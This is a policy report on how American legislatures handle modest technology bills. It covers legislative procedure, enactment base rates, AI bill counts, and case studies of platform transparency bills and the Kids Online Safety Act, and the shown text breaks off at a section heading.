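# Why Modest Technology Bills Fail in American Legislatures, and What Their Record Predicts for AI Safety Law

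## How bills become law or die in American legislatures

Congress and the fifty state legislatures both pass laws governing technology companies. Since 2017, their members have proposed many limited rules, such as requiring platforms to share data with researchers, services for children to include safeguards, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers to publish safety reports. Most of the federal bills have died. Meanwhile, several states have enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them. California and New York did so in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

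One reading of the federal record is that even modest technology bills fail in American legislatures, so the AI safety bills now pending will probably fail too. Testing this hypothesis requires examining the bills that passed as well as those that died, and understanding legislative procedure. A bill that no committee took up and a bill that a governor vetoed both count as failures, but a sponsor trying again would have to overcome a different obstacle in each case.

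### What counts as a modest bill

A modest bill imposes duties to disclose, report, undergo audits or take reasonable care. It does not require a licence, ban a product or break up a company.

California and New York have enacted modest AI safety laws, neither of which requires developers to get permission to train or release a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes once a model crosses a threshold. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), signed that December, has a similar requirement. It also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the survey of American state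 law in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme in which a developer would need approval both before developing a frontier model and before deploying it. Licensing was not always a fringe position in the industry. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

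Whether a bill between these extremes counts as "modest" is open to dispute, most sharply when it requires audits. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as unique in the country. When a bipartisan bill in Congress proposed audits, the trade group NetChoice objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported the opposite worry from J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said that without federal staff to enforce the bill, "it's just words on paper." Both objections have merit, because an auditor sees internal records that a published report leaves out, and a duty that nobody checks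 is easy to ignore. It therefore seems safer to define modesty by the kind of duty a bill imposes, which anyone can read in the text, than by how heavy the burden is.

Agreement on modest rules in the abstract also does not reliably predict support for a particular bill. The law professor Peter Salib is himself sceptical of AI regulation in general, but in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) he called it puzzling that writers accept that catastrophic AI risks call for targeted rules and then oppose the targeted bill once there is one.

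### The path through Congress

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100, and it works in numbered two-year terms. The current term, the 119th Congress, runs from 3 January 2025 to 3 January 2027. Any member can introduce a bill, which the chamber then refers to one or more committees according to its subject. Technology bills usually go to the commerce or judiciary committees. Most bills never get past committee, where the chair decides whether to hold a hearing and can refuse.

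If the chair takes up a bill, the important meeting is the markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House science committee held a markup on 11 September 2024 and approved three AI bills on research, small business and education. All three had bipartisan support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which had endorsed them. Approval makes a bill eligible for a floor vote but does not guarantee one.

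In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule. They usually bring up uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The Rules Committee, an arm of the leadership, sets the terms for each contested bill, which then needs a simple majority. Members can bypass the leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if a majority of the House signs it. This rarely works, but in 2025 it brought the Epstein Files Transparency Act to the floor over Speaker Mike Johnson's objections, according to The Independent.

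In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports, a tactic known as the filibuster. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt, and Congress used the exemption in 2025 to pass a 330-page law, as Tauberer (2025) pointed out in *Congress’s productive 2025 (And don’t let anyone tell you otherwise)*. But reconciliation covers taxes and spending, and a reporting duty for AI developers would be hard to fit into it. The Senate usually passes small bills by unanimous consent, which requires no roll call but fails if one senator objects. The bill can still pass by the slower route after an objection, but that takes days of floor time that the majority leader has to find.

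Both chambers must pass the same text, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in 2024. That December it was still pending in the House. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said Republican leaders there were committed to moving it. The Congress ended a few weeks later without a House vote.

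Official figures suggest that bills commonly pass one chamber but not the other. Between January and August 2026, the House passed 291 of its own bills and the Senate passed 20 House bills, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). In the same months, the Senate passed 77 of its own bills and the House passed 21 Senate bills. The figures do not follow a single set of bills, since some had passed their first chamber in 2025, but the gap is so wide that this explains little of it.

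If the chambers pass different versions of a bill, one can accept the other's text, or they can appoint a conference committee to negotiate. Conferences have become rare, and the same official table shows one bill in conference and no completed conference report over those eight months. A bill that clears both chambers goes to the president, who can sign it, veto it, or let it become law unsigned after ten days, not counting Sundays. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Trump vetoed nothing in that period.

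A bill that has not become law when a Congress ends dies, and its sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number to try again, according to UCF's library guide *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*. Its text may still survive in another bill, because members attach smaller measures to must-pass bills such as the annual defense authorization. Much of what Congress has enacted on AI passed this way. The defense act for 2026 set up a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on AI futures, and it restricted the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to a list by Wagstaff (2026).

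### How the states differ

State bills follow roughly the same path as federal ones, through committees, two chambers (one in Nebraska) and a governor, but on a much tighter timetable. Many legislatures sit for only a few months a year, and the Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every other year. Internal deadlines kill bills that have not left committee by a certain date and force decisions that Congress can put off for two years.

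In most states one party holds both chambers and the governorship, and few state chambers have anything like the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. A determined majority can therefore pass the bills it wants, and opposition strong enough to stop a bill tends to come from within the majority party or from the governor.

Governors bargain over the wording of small bills, which presidents seldom do. In New York, the legislature can hold a bill for months after passing it while its staff and the governor's staff go through the text line by line. The governor then signs on condition that the legislature enact agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the next year. California's governor has to sign or veto a bill as it stands, so the bargaining comes before the final vote, and the bill can die if the two sides don't agree.

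States also differ greatly in the share of bills that reach the floor. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018), a study of more than a million state bills, found that fewer than 15 percent reached the floor of the chamber where they began in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with 75 percent in Colorado and Arkansas. Rules probably account for part of this difference, since Colorado's constitution entitles every bill to a vote in committee.

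### Ways to fail

Bills most often fail by staying in committee without a vote, which leaves almost no record. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that two North Carolina AI bills with enforcement provisions, House Bill 934 and Senate Bill 735, remain in committee and that legislators have voted neither down. Without a vote to examine, outsiders can do little more than guess why. The chair may have disliked the bills, run out of time, or seen another route as easier. Someone who took part in creating the state's AI Leadership Council recalled that at least one member had expected no legislation and had looked to an executive order instead.

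Bills that pass committee but never reach the floor leave more evidence. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal privacy bill, cleared its committee in 2022 and went no further. The markup of its successor fell through in 2024 over a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that nothing comparable had replaced it.

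A bill can also pass committees in both chambers, or even both full chambers, and still fail because the two chambers never agree on a single version. The Kids Online Safety Act failed this way in 2024, after the Senate passed one version and a House committee approved another.

A vetoed bill comes closer to becoming law than other failed bills, since both chambers have already agreed on its text. Vetoes are also the easiest failures to study, because one named person makes the decision and usually gives reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, lists regulatory fragmentation among the concerns behind his decision.

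Courts can block a law after it is enacted. In September 2023, a federal judge blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which set rules for online services that children use, a year after the governor signed it and before it took effect. Congress can also override state laws, which is called preemption. A law that a court has suspended still counts as a success in passage rates.

### How often bills pass

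*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) provides the best long series of data on Congress. It covers all 68,863 House and Senate bills from 2001 to 2015 and excludes resolutions, most of which cannot become law. Congress enacted 2,513 of the bills, or 3.6 percent. For 87 percent of all the bills, the latest available text was the version the sponsor introduced, because they had not advanced far enough to be amended.

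That 3.6 percent is a base rate, the share of past cases that had a given outcome, and the 68,863 bills are its reference class, the set of cases used to calculate that share. Changing the class changes the rate. On this basis, a bill requiring AI developers to report accidents has about a 4 in 100 chance of becoming law on the day a senator introduces it, if nothing else is known. If it reaches the floor, its chance is higher, even if its text hasn't changed. Eidelman and colleagues also collected federal bills for comparison, and 23,000 of 172,000, about 13 in 100, reached the floor. If 4 in 100 bills become law and 13 in 100 reach the floor, then more than a quarter of those that reach the floor become law. This estimate is rough because the two datasets cover different years.

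As a baseline, Nay estimated each bill's chance of becoming law from the past enactment rate in its chamber, then tried to make more accurate predictions. At introduction, facts about the sponsor and the committee predicted enactment better than the bill's wording did. That fits the procedure, because early on a bill's chances depend most on whether somebody with power over the schedule wants it.

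The count of enacted bills can misrepresent which proposals became law. H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing taxes for service members, but shortly before enactment it was the 906-page Affordable Care Act. The count treats it as one successful bill. It also counts as a failure any bill that became law as part of a larger act. The Fulcrum similarly criticizes press tallies of new laws for missing bills folded into omnibus acts.

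Recent Congresses have been well below Nay's average. The 118th (2023–2024) passed 274 laws, the fewest in modern history according to Legis1, a legislative news service. Rogers (2025) gives 636 "bills passed" out of 19,316 introduced for the same Congress, a rate of 3.3 percent, but that count evidently includes measures that did not become law. Counting only the 274 laws, the rate is 1.4 percent.

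As of 23 November 2026, the National Archives listed 149 laws from the 119th Congress, with 72 from the first session on its *119th Congress* list and 77 from the second on its *Public Laws* list. House members introduced about 6,900 bills in 2025, judging by the numbering in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026), and 3,265 more by the end of August 2026. Senate bill numbers had reached 4,791 by mid-June, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* page. Together, these counts give about 15,000 bills, of which about 1 percent have become law so far. That share will rise because Congress enacts more of its laws late in a term, as TribLive noted from historical data. Of the 149 laws, 47 date from 2 September 2026 or later.

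Land transfers, memorials and benefits for veterans make up much of the list of this year's laws, and no title mentions artificial intelligence. One entry, the Romance Scam Prevention Act, bears on the hypothesis about modest bills because it puts a disclosure duty on technology companies and became law under its own name. President Trump signed it on 20 October 2026. As introduced, it required dating services to warn users who had exchanged messages with an account banned for fraud.

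States pass a far larger share of the legislation they consider than Congress does. Eidelman and colleagues say that over 30 percent of state legislation is enacted, but they mention this figure only in passing. They measured and modelled floor action, which an average of 41 percent of legislation received across the states. The 30 percent figure may also include resolutions, which pass much more easily than bills.

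### Counts of AI bills

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 for a workshop poster at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Three had passed, none of them on AI safety, and one had been declined. Another 89 had stalled in committee, 26 had received no action after introduction, 13 were waiting on a legislative calendar and 14 had expired.

The poster also gives an "action rate" of 4.23 percent, against 6.25 percent for all bills, but the 4.23 percent does not match the poster's own counts. The stated formula, passed plus declined bills divided by all proposed bills, gives 4 out of 150, or 2.67 percent, and no whole number of bills out of 150 gives 4.23 percent. The listed outcomes also sum to 146, and reach 150 only if one adds a box labelled "End (4)", which looks like the subtotal of the three passed bills and the one declined. Six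 bills out of 142 would give 4.23 percent, so the figure may be left over from an earlier version of the dataset, but this is a guess. The abstract, *From Proposals to Enactment*, repeats the percentage without the counts, and a 2026 position paper, *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, repeats it too. The usable result is that 3 of the 150 bills passed, or 2 percent.

Even that depends on what counts as an AI bill. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites a count of 181 AI-related federal bills in 2023 alone from the AI Index, an annual Stanford report. The Brennan Center for Justice counted more than 150 for 2023 and 2024, according to VCU's Wilder School. The poster's 150 bills over more than eight years must therefore be a selection, though the poster describes its dataset as comprehensive. Its most striking finding, that bills with more sponsors were more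 likely to stall, is weaker still. The finding has a p-value of 0.027 in a model with twelve predictors, and the correction for multiple tests described in the poster would normally require a value below about 0.004.

Counts of how many state AI bills became law in 2025 differ by a factor of two. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database that listed 1,065 AI bills active that year, of which governors had signed 219, or 21 percent, by August. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, counted roughly 100 new laws from a similar number of bills. In July 2026 the GW Regulatory Studies Center reported nearly 1,200 bills and 150 laws, about 13 percent, without saying which years it covered. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* counted only 386 bills. Much of the disagreement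 presumably comes from different standards for how central AI must be to a bill.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance* is a larger study, covering 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the NeurIPS poster, find that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement across parties decided which bills were enacted. They also find that states enact AI bills at eight times the federal rate. If the federal rate is 2 percent, as in the earlier dataset, the state rate is about 16 percent, in the middle of the other estimates.

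Most of these state laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. They mainly concern how state agencies use AI and how to protect consumers and children, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa. Only two of the 2025 laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put general safety duties on the developers of frontier models, so a rate of 10 or 20 percent for state AI bills mostly describes bills that impose no such duties.

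## Platform transparency bills in Congress and the states

Legislators tried to make social media companies disclose information years before they tried it with AI developers. Their bills are a useful comparison for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because most of them require a company only to publish information, report it to an official or show it to researchers, not to change its product. Neither of the two federal bills described here has become law. The legislatures of California, New York and Colorado each passed a bill, but all three bills then met resistance in court or from a governor.

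The earlier federal bill is the Honest Ads Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced in October 2017, after Facebook disclosed that Russian buyers had placed political ads on its platform. It would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors to keep a public file on anyone who spent more than $500 on political ads, including the price and the intended audience, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *The Honest Ads Act*. In March 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that the company supported the bill but that it didn't seem likely to pass. Congressional staff and campaigners said in Quartz's *Facebook’s Quiet Battle to Kill the First Transparency Law* that Facebook was working against it. The bill got one subcommittee hearing. In March 2019 the House voted 234 to 193, on party lines, to pass a sweeping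 elections bill that included its text, but the Republican Senate did not take that bill up, as Next TV's *Sen. Klobuchar Calls for Honest Ads Act Markup ASAP* reported. That October Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass the Honest Ads Act on its own. John Thune, the Republican whip, objected on behalf of unnamed absent colleagues, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2019). Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in 2022 and 2023, and ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.1989 in Other Congresses* lists no action on either version after its referral to committee.

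### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) goes further, because it would open platforms' internal data to outside researchers. Its main sponsors, Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware and Republican Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, argue that nobody outside the companies can tell how much harm platforms do, since the companies hold the evidence. "We cannot let Big Tech grade its own homework," Coons said in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

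The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) sets out a procedure for giving researchers data from platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. A researcher at an American university or nonprofit sends a proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. The NSF judges the proposal's scientific merit and decides what data the project needs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then sets privacy and security safeguards, such as encryption or a log of everything the researcher types.

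The platform can appeal on the ground that it cannot supply the data, that supplying it would create serious security or privacy weaknesses, or that the safeguards are too weak. Otherwise it must provide access. A researcher who doesn't get the data can sue for a court order or ask the FTC to act. Before publication, the FTC checks that the findings do not expose personal information or trade secrets.

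The bill would also direct the FTC to write rules requiring platforms to give the public a searchable archive of ads and a collection of widely seen posts, updated within a day where practicable. A post would need at least 10,000 viewers to count as widely seen. Platforms would also report publicly at least twice a year on how their algorithms rank and recommend content, and would publish statistics on posts that broke their rules.

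The bill would also protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits when they collect public information from a platform by automated means, if they take steps to protect users' privacy. That protection helps explain why the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the bill. Its policy director said that people who study platforms now work under the threat of serious legal liability.

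PATA has lost several of its stronger provisions since Coons first released a draft in 2021. According to a summary from his office, an early draft set the threshold at 25 million users, half the later figure, and created a new office inside the FTC to run the programme. It would also have penalised platforms much more harshly by changing Section 230, the 1996 law that shields them from liability for what their users post. A platform that withheld data from approved researchers could have lost that shield in a lawsuit if its refusal had contributed significantly to the harm. The 2023 bill also dropped a provision that favoured the companies, which let platforms object to the publication of a finished paper, and leaves that review to the FTC.

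Coons did not formally introduce the bill until 21 December 2022, thirteen days before that Congress ended. That version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), doubled the threshold and dropped the new office but kept the Section 230 penalty. Coons removed the penalty before reintroducing the bill in June 2023, and the number of sponsors rose from four to six, three from each party. Perrino (2023), in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, also reports that Coons had offered PATA as an amendment to the STOP CSAM Act, which deals with child sexual abuse material, at a Judiciary Committee markup that May and then withdrawn it. The 2023 bill went to the Commerce Committee and expired with that Congress.

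Coons and Cassidy introduced the current version, S. 3292, on 1 December 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025) and announced it five weeks later. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined them in January 2026. The bill is again with the Commerce Committee, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes on it as of August. It will die on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

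Removing the Section 230 penalty may have helped attract sponsors in 2023, but it did not get the bill a committee vote. No senator has had to vote on PATA, so none has had to explain a vote against it. There is some evidence of what the objections might be from the Kids Online Safety Act, which once had its own provision on researcher access. Its sponsors replaced that provision with a set of studies by the National Academies. Jurecic (2024), in *The Kids Online Safety Act and the State of Tech Policy*, cites reporting that the provision had met opposition from industry and from conservatives worried about censorship.

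Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy director who founded the tech advocacy group Chamber of Progress, offers a more mundane explanation. He told Fung in *Congress hasn't been able to make social media safer* that senators often refuse to let a rival's bill advance unless their own does too. Either explanation would fit PATA's history, and both could be true.

### California's AB 587

California's Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587) required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Much of the report concerned five kinds of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances. For each kind, a company had to state whether and how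 its terms defined it, describe its policies, and report how many posts it had flagged, removed or demoted. The bill did not give researchers access to internal data.

The bill's author was Jesse Gabriel, a Democrat in the state Assembly. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, and the Senate did amend it. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2022) lists the changes. Companies would report twice a year instead of quarterly and would no longer have to disclose internal guidelines or training materials. Only the attorney general and the city attorneys of the largest cities could enforce the law. But the Senate also made the bill tougher by removing a 30-day period in which companies could fix a violation and setting a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

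The industry had fought the bill, but few legislators opposed it. On 30 August 2022 the Senate passed it by 33 votes to 3, and the Assembly accepted the amended text by 66 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB587*. Governor Newsom signed it two weeks later. The serious challenge came in September 2023, when X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, sued to block it.

### The compelled-speech argument

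X mainly argued that AB 587 forced it to speak. Courts have held that the First Amendment prevents the government from compelling people to speak, just as it prevents the government from silencing them. A law that requires a particular message changes what the speaker would otherwise have said, so courts treat it as regulating the content of speech. Such a law normally has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and states rarely succeed.

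Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court made it still easier for states to defend laws that compel purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. The state needs to show little more than a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. The outcome for AB 587 therefore depended heavily on whether the reports it required counted as commercial speech.

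California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. It did not tell companies to ban hate speech or even to have a policy on it. A company with no policy could say so, and a company with one only had to describe what it already did. In December 2023, the federal trial judge accepted this argument and refused to suspend the law. The judge reasoned that a report about a controversial subject was not itself controversial and would help consumers decide which platforms to use.

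The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. *X Corp. v. Bonta* held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and did not propose a sale, and companies had no economic reason to make them. The reports also required a company to reveal its opinions on disputed political questions. Saying whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation, for example, means taking a position. The judges thought it made no difference that the company had already written its position into a policy, because otherwise a state could compel almost any disclosure by a business, however political. They gave the example of a law requiring a social media company to reveal its managers' political affiliations, which some customers might well want to know.

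Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. The court found that the state could have informed consumers with a less intrusive rule, such as one requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or to publish a sample of the posts it had removed. But the judges declined to say whether either alternative would be constitutional. Eric Goldman, a law professor and longstanding critic of AB 587, objected in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the suggested laws are not really alternatives if they might also be invalid.

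The state settled in early 2025. According to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, it agreed that the sections on content categories violated the First Amendment and paid X $345,576 in costs, and X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. A court made the settlement final that March. Companies no longer have to report on hate speech, disinformation or the other listed categories, but they must still publish their terms of service, report changes twice a year and explain how they enforce the terms. Gabriel told Politico he was disappointed but glad that "important provisions" remained, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*.

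The ruling threatens some disclosure laws more than others. Two other appeals courts had applied the easier test to disclosure rules in Texas and Florida, though the Supreme Court later set aside their decisions on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those rules from AB 587 because they covered moderation in general and did not name controversial subjects. PATA's rules on moderation statistics look closer to those in Texas and Florida, since platforms would sort the figures by their own policies.

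Requiring AI developers to describe their safety tests also seems less like compelling a political opinion than requiring platforms to define hate speech. A developer could still object that the state was forcing it to adopt an official view of which risks are catastrophic, and the reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bonta* would give that objection some support. A legislature can reduce this legal risk by requiring companies to report facts about what they did, not their opinions.

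### New York and Colorado

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act closely follows AB 587. It also applies to social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, requires reports to the attorney general twice a year on nearly the same categories of content, and carries penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California.

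The Ninth Circuit covers western states, and its decisions do not bind federal courts in New York, so that timing was less reckless than it sounds. New York had also joined sixteen other states and the District of Columbia in a brief to the Ninth Circuit in the California case. X sued New York in June 2025, arguing that the new law had the same defect as California's. The law's sponsors, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Assemblymember Grace Lee, responded that it required only straightforward information from companies. California had made essentially the same argument and lost, but a different appeals court could accept it.

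Colorado's Senate Bill 25-086 failed at an earlier stage, and for a different reason. It had sponsors from both parties and support from prosecutors, who wanted faster help from platforms in cases involving drugs, guns and the exploitation of children. The bill included an ordinary transparency measure that would have required annual reports to the attorney general, including on how minors used each platform. But it would also have required platforms to answer search warrants within 72 hours and to remove users within 24 hours of finding that they had broken certain rules. Because removing users goes well beyond disclosure, the bill only partly fits the definition of a modest bill.

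The Senate passed SB 25-086 by 28 to 5 and the House by 46 to 18. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 24 April 2025, objecting that it would erode privacy and push companies into policing their users' speech. He particularly criticized the removal rule, under which someone might lose their account because of a malicious complaint. The next day the Senate voted 29 to 6 to override the veto. An override also needed 44 of the 65 votes in the House, two fewer than the bill had received the first time. House members instead postponed the question until after the session ended, which killed the bill without a direct vote on the override.

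The veto is weak evidence that governors reject transparency laws, because Polis objected mainly to the duties to act on users and their accounts. It does show that a large majority may count for little once a governor of the same party objects. Democrats controlled both chambers, and many who had voted for the bill evidently did not want to choose between it and Polis.

### Privacy, cost and pressure on moderation

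Another objection to these bills, besides free speech, is that giving outsiders access to platform data can endanger privacy. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz, and the scandal broke in 2018, three years before Coons released the first draft of PATA. To address this concern, the 2023 bill excludes private messages, biometric data and precise locations from what researchers can request. It also forbids researchers to re-identify users and bars government bodies from seeking the data from researchers. Because private messages are excluded, nobody could use the programme to study how abuse or false claims spread through them.

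Companies also complain about the work involved. When AB 587 passed, the trade group CCIA said that the law and another California bill carried "heavy compliance requirements along with costly penalties". According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's justice department expected to spend $414,000 on AB 587 in the first year and $711,000 a year after that. The analysis gives no estimate for the companies, so their complaint is hard to judge. Sponsors have mostly responded by exempting smaller firms and requiring less frequent reports. PATA also limits researchers to data that a platform can feasibly provide without undue burden.

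Opponents of AB 587 also warned that detailed reports would give terrorists, scammers and child predators "roadmaps" for getting around a platform's defences. The legislature's staff took this seriously, but thought public scrutiny might also expose weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and found it hard to say which effect would be larger. The Senate partly conceded the point by removing training materials and internal guidelines from the required disclosures. AI developers could raise the same worry about publishing the details of tests for dangerous capabilities.

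The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure can be used to pressure companies. A state that cannot order a platform to remove lawful posts can still make it publish embarrassing figures. Supporters of AB 587 gave critics some grounds for suspicion. *Governor Newsom Signs Nation-Leading Social Media Transparency Measure* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2022) includes a statement welcoming the law because it would show how platforms help spread hatred, false claims and "other dangerous content". The sponsors' defence was that the law penalised a company only for failing to post its terms or for missing or misleading reports, and never for its moderation decisions. That accurately describes the legal duty. The Ninth Circuit accepted that companies would face a public backlash however they moderated, although it gave no weight to whether state officials had intended this.

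### Researcher access in the European Union

The European Union has already enacted something close to the first half of PATA. Article 40 of its 2022 Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers vetted by national regulators access to data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children. As in PATA, a company can ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The EU was still working out the procedure when Perrino described it in June 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The EU example shows that researcher access can become law and that regulators can enforce it, even against companies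 that resist. It is weaker evidence about PATA's chances in Congress, because Article 40 passed as one piece of a very large law, in a system with no Senate filibuster and no First Amendment.

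## The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is still not law, but it has come much further than PATA, which has never had a committee vote. A Senate committee has approved KOSA three times since 2022, the full Senate passed it once, 91 to 3, and in June 2026 the House passed a weaker bill that shares part of its text.

KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care that the design of their services does not harm users under 17. In negligence law, a company that owes a duty of care is at fault if it is less careful than a reasonable company would be. KOSA would apply that standard to features such as endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms. It would also require protective default settings for minors and better controls for parents. KOSA only narrowly counts as a modest bill, because a duty of care can force a company to change its product, which a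 reporting rule cannot.

### How the Senate text changed

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, had copied. They included research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee that October. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, introduced KOSA four months later.

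The first version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would have given platforms a duty to "act in the best interests of a minor" and to prevent harms such as the promotion of self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in July 2022. That November, more than 90 civil liberties and LGBTQ groups asked Senate leaders to drop it. They pointed out that officials disagree about what is good for children, and that the bill would have let state attorneys general enforce the duty. A conservative attorney general might claim that posts about gender identity harmed teenagers, and platforms might remove such posts everywhere to avoid a lawsuit. Congress left KOSA out of its year-end spending law, and the bill expired.

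Blumenthal and Blackburn narrowed the duty when they reintroduced the bill in May 2023. A platform would have to take "reasonable measures in its design and operation" against a fixed list of harms, including anxiety, depression and eating disorders. The phrase "evidence-informed medical information" limited how officials could interpret the mental health items on the list. The committee approved this version too, but the LGBTQ groups still objected to the role of the attorneys general.

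In February 2024 the sponsors conceded that point and let only the FTC enforce the duty of care, although states could still enforce the rest of the bill. They also dropped the "best interests" language and required platforms to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature". GLAAD, the Trevor Project and several other LGBTQ organisations withdrew their opposition, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still opposed the bill. It soon had more than 60 Senate sponsors, enough to overcome a filibuster.

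The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, then gave the bill floor time, making it one of the few online safety bills in that Congress to get a floor vote (The Washington Times, 2026). Senators voted 86 to 1 to end debate and passed the bill on 30 July 2024 in a package with a children's privacy bill, COPPA 2.0. Only Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden voted against the package. Wyden feared that officials could still use the bill against encryption and against information for gay and transgender teenagers.

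### The House in 2024

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA in September 2024, after Republicans rewrote the duty of care. They replaced the mental health disorders in the list of harms with the promotion of "inherently dangerous acts" likely to cause serious injury, serious emotional disturbance or death. House leaders had worried that a duty to prevent depression or anxiety would let the FTC police lawful speech. The rewrite did not satisfy them and annoyed members who preferred the Senate text.

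The Senate sponsors made one more attempt that December, working with X, which endorsed the result. The endorsement had a chance of influencing House Republicans because X's owner, Elon Musk, was then close to President-elect Trump. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill's aim but that its wording still threatened free speech, and he did not bring it to the floor. The bill expired on 3 January 2025.

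When the sponsors reintroduced KOSA in May 2025 as S. 1748, they kept "reasonable care" but limited the duty further. The FTC could not enforce it "based upon the viewpoint of users", and it would cover depression and anxiety only when they had "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms" and were related to compulsive use. The sponsors had now accommodated LGBTQ groups and then X, and each had dropped its objections or endorsed the bill, but House leaders, who controlled the schedule, had not changed their position.

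### The KIDS Act of 2026

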